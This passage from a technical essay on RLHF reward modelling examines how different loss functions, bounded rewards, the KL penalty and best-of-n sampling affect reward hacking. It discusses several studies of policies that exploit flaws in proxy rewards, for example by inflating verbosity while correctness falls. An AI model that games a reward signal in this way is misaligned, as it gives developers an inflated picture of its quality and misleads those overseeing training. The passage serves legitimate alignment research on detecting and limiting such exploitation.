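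A cap also leaves little signal among the best responses. If two excellent answers have expected grades of 3.90 and 3.98, policy training with $\beta = 1$ raises the better one's probability relative to the other by only 8%. A small scoring error can outweigh that difference. The problem grows as the policy improves, because more of its responses score near the top.

Another way to bound the reward is to use the probability that a response beats a reference answer to the same prompt, as Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) do in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. With scores from an ordinary reward model, this probability is $\sigma(r_y - r_{\text{ref}})$. Their own reward model reads both answers together and predicts which is better. They run it with the answers in both orders and average the results, so two identical answers always get 0.5.

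The logistic curve flattens at both ends. Reward rises at a rate of 0.25 per point of raw score when the response and the reference score equally, but at only 0.007 when the response leads by five points. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because prompts the policy already wins easily contribute little to training, and prompts where the scores are close contribute most. But the curve also flattens when the policy does badly. If all its answers to a prompt are far worse than the reference, their rewards are all near 0 and provide little information about which answer is least bad.

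Part of the apparent protection comes only from shrinking the rewards. Suppose the reference answer and the good response both score 4 and the flawed response scores 9. The win probabilities are 0.5 and 0.993, so with $\beta = 1$ the flawed response's probability rises from 1% to only 1.6%. But a one-point lead over the reference is now worth only 0.23. To give that lead its old influence, the developer has to lower $\beta$ to 0.23, and then the flawed response rises to 8%. That is still much better than the 60% under raw scores, because the curve compresses large gaps more than small ones.

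If the 1% response really were five points better, the policy would also produce it only 8% of the time.

Xu and colleagues report training policies to a relatively large KL divergence without reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward), and they credit the robustness of their pairwise reward model. That model both bounds the reward and reads two answers at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the bound. They also cite two methods with similar aims. One passes a centered reward through the logistic function, and the other subtracts the reward of baseline responses collected in advance.

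### Doubling the reward halves the penalty

The best policy depends only on $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. In the example with three kinds of response, doubling all the scores without a cap moves a policy with $\beta = 1$ to the row for $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who compared the original reward model with its doubled copy at $\beta = 1$ would find gold rewards of 2.59 and 2.27, and might conclude that the doubled copy was easier to exploit, even though both models rank the responses in the same order.

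Reward models trained with different losses produce scores on very different scales, so comparing them at the same $\beta$ mostly measures the difference in scale. A fairer test compares the policies' gold rewards at the same KL divergence, or first rescales the rewards to have the same spread within a prompt.

Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Its KL divergence is also the same for every reward model that avoids ties:

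$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.0 for n = 405. If 1% of responses are flawed and score higher than all others, best-of-n picks a flawed one 4% of the time with four draws, 47% with 64 and 98% with 405. These rates are the same whether the flawed responses win by 0.1 points or by five. Best-of-n therefore tests whether a loss makes the reward model rank bad responses highest, while policy training also depends on how far above the others they score.

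Lee and colleagues' comparison of ratings with rating differences already meets this standard, because both methods chose among the same 1,000 responses. However, the ratings came from reward models instead of people.

### Limits in training and limits in use

| Loss | Highest score a new response can get | Does training push back on a gap that is too wide? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, linear head | No limit | Yes |
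| Classification, expected grade | Top grade | Yes |
| Ordinal, on ratings | No limit | Yes, except beyond the outer thresholds |
| Difference regression | No limit | Yes |
| Plain, margin or scaled Bradley-Terry | No limit | Only where labels conflict |
| Soft label | No limit | Yes, past the target gap |
| Ordinal, on comparisons | No limit | Yes, except for the strongest grade |

A loss that penalizes extreme scores controls only the scores of responses similar to those in the training data, and a policy optimized against the reward model can learn to produce responses unlike any that people graded.

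None of these limits can correct an error that is already in the labels, such as a consistent preference for assertive answers.

### Adding ratings to pairwise training

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that regression can make a pairwise reward harder to exploit. Its reward model, SMORM, is a language model with two heads. A pairwise head learns from preferences with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and an attribute head learns to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings with squared error. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so both losses shape the features the heads share. The developer can then use the pairwise score, the average of the attribute scores, or a combination of the two.

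Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, then tested it on unfamiliar prompts by optimizing policies on prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They used PPO on 20,000 prompts and best-of-n, with up to 405 responses per prompt, on 1,000 others. With 2-billion-parameter Gemma models as both policy and reward model, the gold reward changed as follows.

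| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-n, as n grew |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairwise heads for quality and length | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Pairwise loss plus a text-generation loss | Rose | Fell |
| Pairwise and attribute models trained separately, then averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but did worse than plain Bradley-Terry |
| SMORM | Did best | Did best |

Plain Bradley-Terry showed the classic pattern of reward hacking under PPO when the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. Its gold reward rose slowly and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. SMORM's gold reward rose throughout. But when the reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, plain Bradley-Terry showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts.

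In a further test on 500 Unified-Feedback prompts, GPT-4o preferred the SMORM-trained policy in 75.7% of comparisons and the plain Bradley-Terry policy in 23.8%. The test used 40,000 Unified-Feedback preferences and the HelpSteer2 ratings.

SMORM's advantage in resisting exploitation must come from the features that joint training produces, not from a bounded score. Policies trained on the pairwise head alone did about as well as those trained on the combined score, even though the pairwise head's output has no limit.

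The Gemma test on unfamiliar prompts doesn't show whether those features are better because of the squared-error loss or the additional labels, because it didn't include a model trained on the same attribute ratings with pairwise losses. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rated responses that also appeared among the Skywork pairs, so SMORM was trained on no new responses. However, its training data included up to five human ratings for responses that were marked only as chosen or rejected in the plain model's data. The two separately trained models had the same information and did worse, so the labels alone weren't enough, and sharing the features clearly helped.

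Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't settle this either. They first prove that a response with a pairwise score of $r_s$ has an average attribute score of at least $c\,r_s - \varepsilon$. The proof treats the shared features as fixed, so the same bound would hold if a developer froze a plain Bradley-Terry model and fitted an attribute head afterwards. The bound therefore can't explain why training the heads together helps. Their second theorem shows that adding related ratings reduces the model's error by providing more information about its shared parameters. Ratings would add information under other losses too, which favors the labels over the loss as the explanation.

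They also suggest that several attributes are harder to exploit than one, because the policy has to improve all of them at once. But a policy can raise the average without improving every attribute. If it gains one point each on verbosity and complexity and loses half a point each on helpfulness and correctness, its average over five attributes still rises by 0.2.

One control does hold the label information constant. Zhang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both the ratings and the pairs. The attribute head scored 56.8 on RewardBench, compared with 51.3 for regression alone. Because the pairs came from the ratings and added no information, the pairwise loss itself must have improved the regression. The control doesn't show that regression protects a pairwise reward from exploitation, and Zhang and colleagues trained no policies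 for it. The regression baseline was also close to chance, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues' regression models averaged 75.6 with HelpSteer2.

PPO ran without a KL penalty in the policy tests, so policies trained on different rewards could end up at different distances from the starting model. The best-of-n results are more reliable on this point because they compare reward models at equal n. SMORM also ranked responses more accurately, which would reduce exploitation whatever loss produced the better ranking. With 40,000 preferences and a Gemma base model, its pairwise head scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for plain Bradley-Terry.

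Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute head to grade responses during PPO, which gives a clue about how policies exploited the plain Bradley-Terry model. When that model supplied the reward, grades for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This result is informative because the policy never trained against SMORM. When SMORM's pairwise head supplied the reward, all five grades rose, but that test is nearly circular because the reward and the grades came from two heads on the same features.

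### When a correction may only be a change of scale

Raj tested PEBS, the method that converts reward scores into each person's ratings, by using PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Policies trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1, while those trained on the corrected reward did not. The judge's reward differed by 2.16 between the two groups, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Raj registered the test in advance, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of analysis.

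For a single person, PEBS has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that person's slope. The corrected and uncorrected rewards therefore lead to the same set of best policies, and at a KL divergence of 1 the two policies should be identical. A slope below 1 would make training look safer at a fixed $\beta$ only because the policy moves less.

Rescaling is therefore a plausible explanation if the two runs used the same $\beta$. If the policies had the same KL divergence, something else must explain the difference. One possibility is that slopes differ between people. The correction would then move the policy further on some people's prompts and less on others', which can change the average gold reward even when the average KL divergence stays the same. PPO could also contribute, because it doesn't find the best policy exactly and its updates can become unstable when rewards are large. Neither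 explanation implies that PEBS removed a flawed response from the top of the ranking, since a positive slope leaves every ranking unchanged.

### Do smaller error margins mean fewer exploits?

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that an ordinal loss should make reinforcement learning safer because its mistakes are smaller. Their average error margins on RewardBench were 3.83 points for plain Bradley-Terry and 0.50 for the symmetric ordered logit. With $\beta = 1$, errors of those sizes would multiply the worse response's odds relative to the better one by 46 and 1.6, respectively.

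These margins depend on each model's scale, though. The largest error was about five times the average under both losses. A simple rescaling would leave that ratio unchanged, so this rough check gives no evidence of a change beyond scale.

The ordinal model also made fewer errors. Rescaling wouldn't remove that difference, and a policy might benefit from it. But RewardBench contains fixed responses written by ordinary models and people, so we can't tell from these errors how the reward model would score the unusual responses that optimization finds.

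### Policies trained on two NVIDIA reward models

Wang and colleagues trained one policy with PPO on their best pairwise reward model and another on an older regression model. Both policies started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table includes MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 Turbo grades from 1 to 10.

| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Average length, in characters |
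|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO on the pairwise reward | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| PPO on the regression reward | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |

The policy trained on the regression reward improved on MT-Bench, stayed level on AlpacaEval and fell 6.4 points on Arena Hard. This looks like overoptimization, even though the regression reward's scores normally stay within the grading scale. The MT-Bench gain doesn't fit that pattern, but it is less surprising because Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints.

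The two reward models differ in more than their loss. The regression model started from the older Llama 3 and learned only from ratings, while the pairwise model started from Llama 3.1 and learned from both ratings and comparisons. The regression model scored 88.8 on RewardBench, and the pairwise model scored 94.1. The pairwise policy also had a second round of PPO, while a second round didn't help the regression policy. Part of the Arena Hard result may reflect length, because the regression policy's answers became shorter and GPT-4 judges tend to favor longer ones. AlpacaEval corrects for that tendency, and the regression policy's score didn't fall there.

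An unbounded reward scale does not always ruin a policy. Wang and colleagues used the same pairwise reward, whose scores on RewardBench responses covered a range of 36 points, in REINFORCE with a KL weight of only 0.01. At that weight, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a response over its rival by $e^{100}$ for a one-point lead in reward, so the penalty hardly restrained it. Yet the trained policy scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.1 for the starting model. It stayed close to the starting model on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and scored three points higher on a coding test.

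Early stopping probably prevented much of the exploitation that the penalty didn't. Wang and colleagues chose the REINFORCE checkpoint from step 95. In the first round of PPO, they ran 57 steps but kept the policy from step 26. They say they had to save checkpoints so often because PPO was unstable, but overoptimization could also have contributed.

Wang and colleagues' three versions of DPO come closer to isolating the effect of the loss, because all three used the same comparisons and starting model. Arena Hard scores were 52.8 for the plain loss, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with scaling, all slightly below the starting model's score. But they chose the best KL weight for each version separately, which was 0.01 for the plain loss and 0.001 for the other two. The scores suggest that a developer can get similar results from any of these losses after tuning, but they don't show how quickly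 each would fail if optimization continued.

### How much optimization can the labels support?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described overoptimization with an empirical law in 2023. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they used a fixed gold reward model in place of human annotators and found that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or falls. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

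The 2026 paper supplies one. It treats the values of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$, and a share $p$ of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in gold reward satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms come from separate arguments. For the KL budget, the paper shows that for any positive number $t$,

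$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-64 comes close to this limit. Its KL divergence of 3.17 limits the gain to 2.5 standard deviations, and with a perfect reward model the best of 64 draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

$M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. The expected value of any other response is just the average, so a policy can't do better than choose the best relevant response that people compared. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

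The law suggests increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt. With 7,000 comparisons, the data term is 4.9, so moving the policy beyond a KL of 4.9 doesn't increase the guaranteed room for improvement. With 70,000 comparisons, the term is 7.2, and the maximum gain grows by 21%.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The results closely fit the square root of the logarithm of $M$, with an $R^2$ of 97–99%. The law held both for best-of-n and for policies that reweight responses by their reward.

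All these labels were two-way choices, so the experiments don't compare losses for graded labels. The upper bound is more general, because the data argument would still hold if annotators reported the exact value of every response they saw. In this model, preference strength can help a policy get closer to the upper bound on the gain, but it can't raise that bound. With enough well-chosen comparisons, two-way labels already guarantee a gain within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound, so graded labels can improve on that by at most 41%.

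The law also has no term for the kind of error in the opening example, a badly overrated response. Such a response can push the gold reward below its starting level, whereas the law's formula levels off when the data run out. The loss could still matter most through its effect on how often a reward model makes such errors and how large they are relative to its ordinary gaps.
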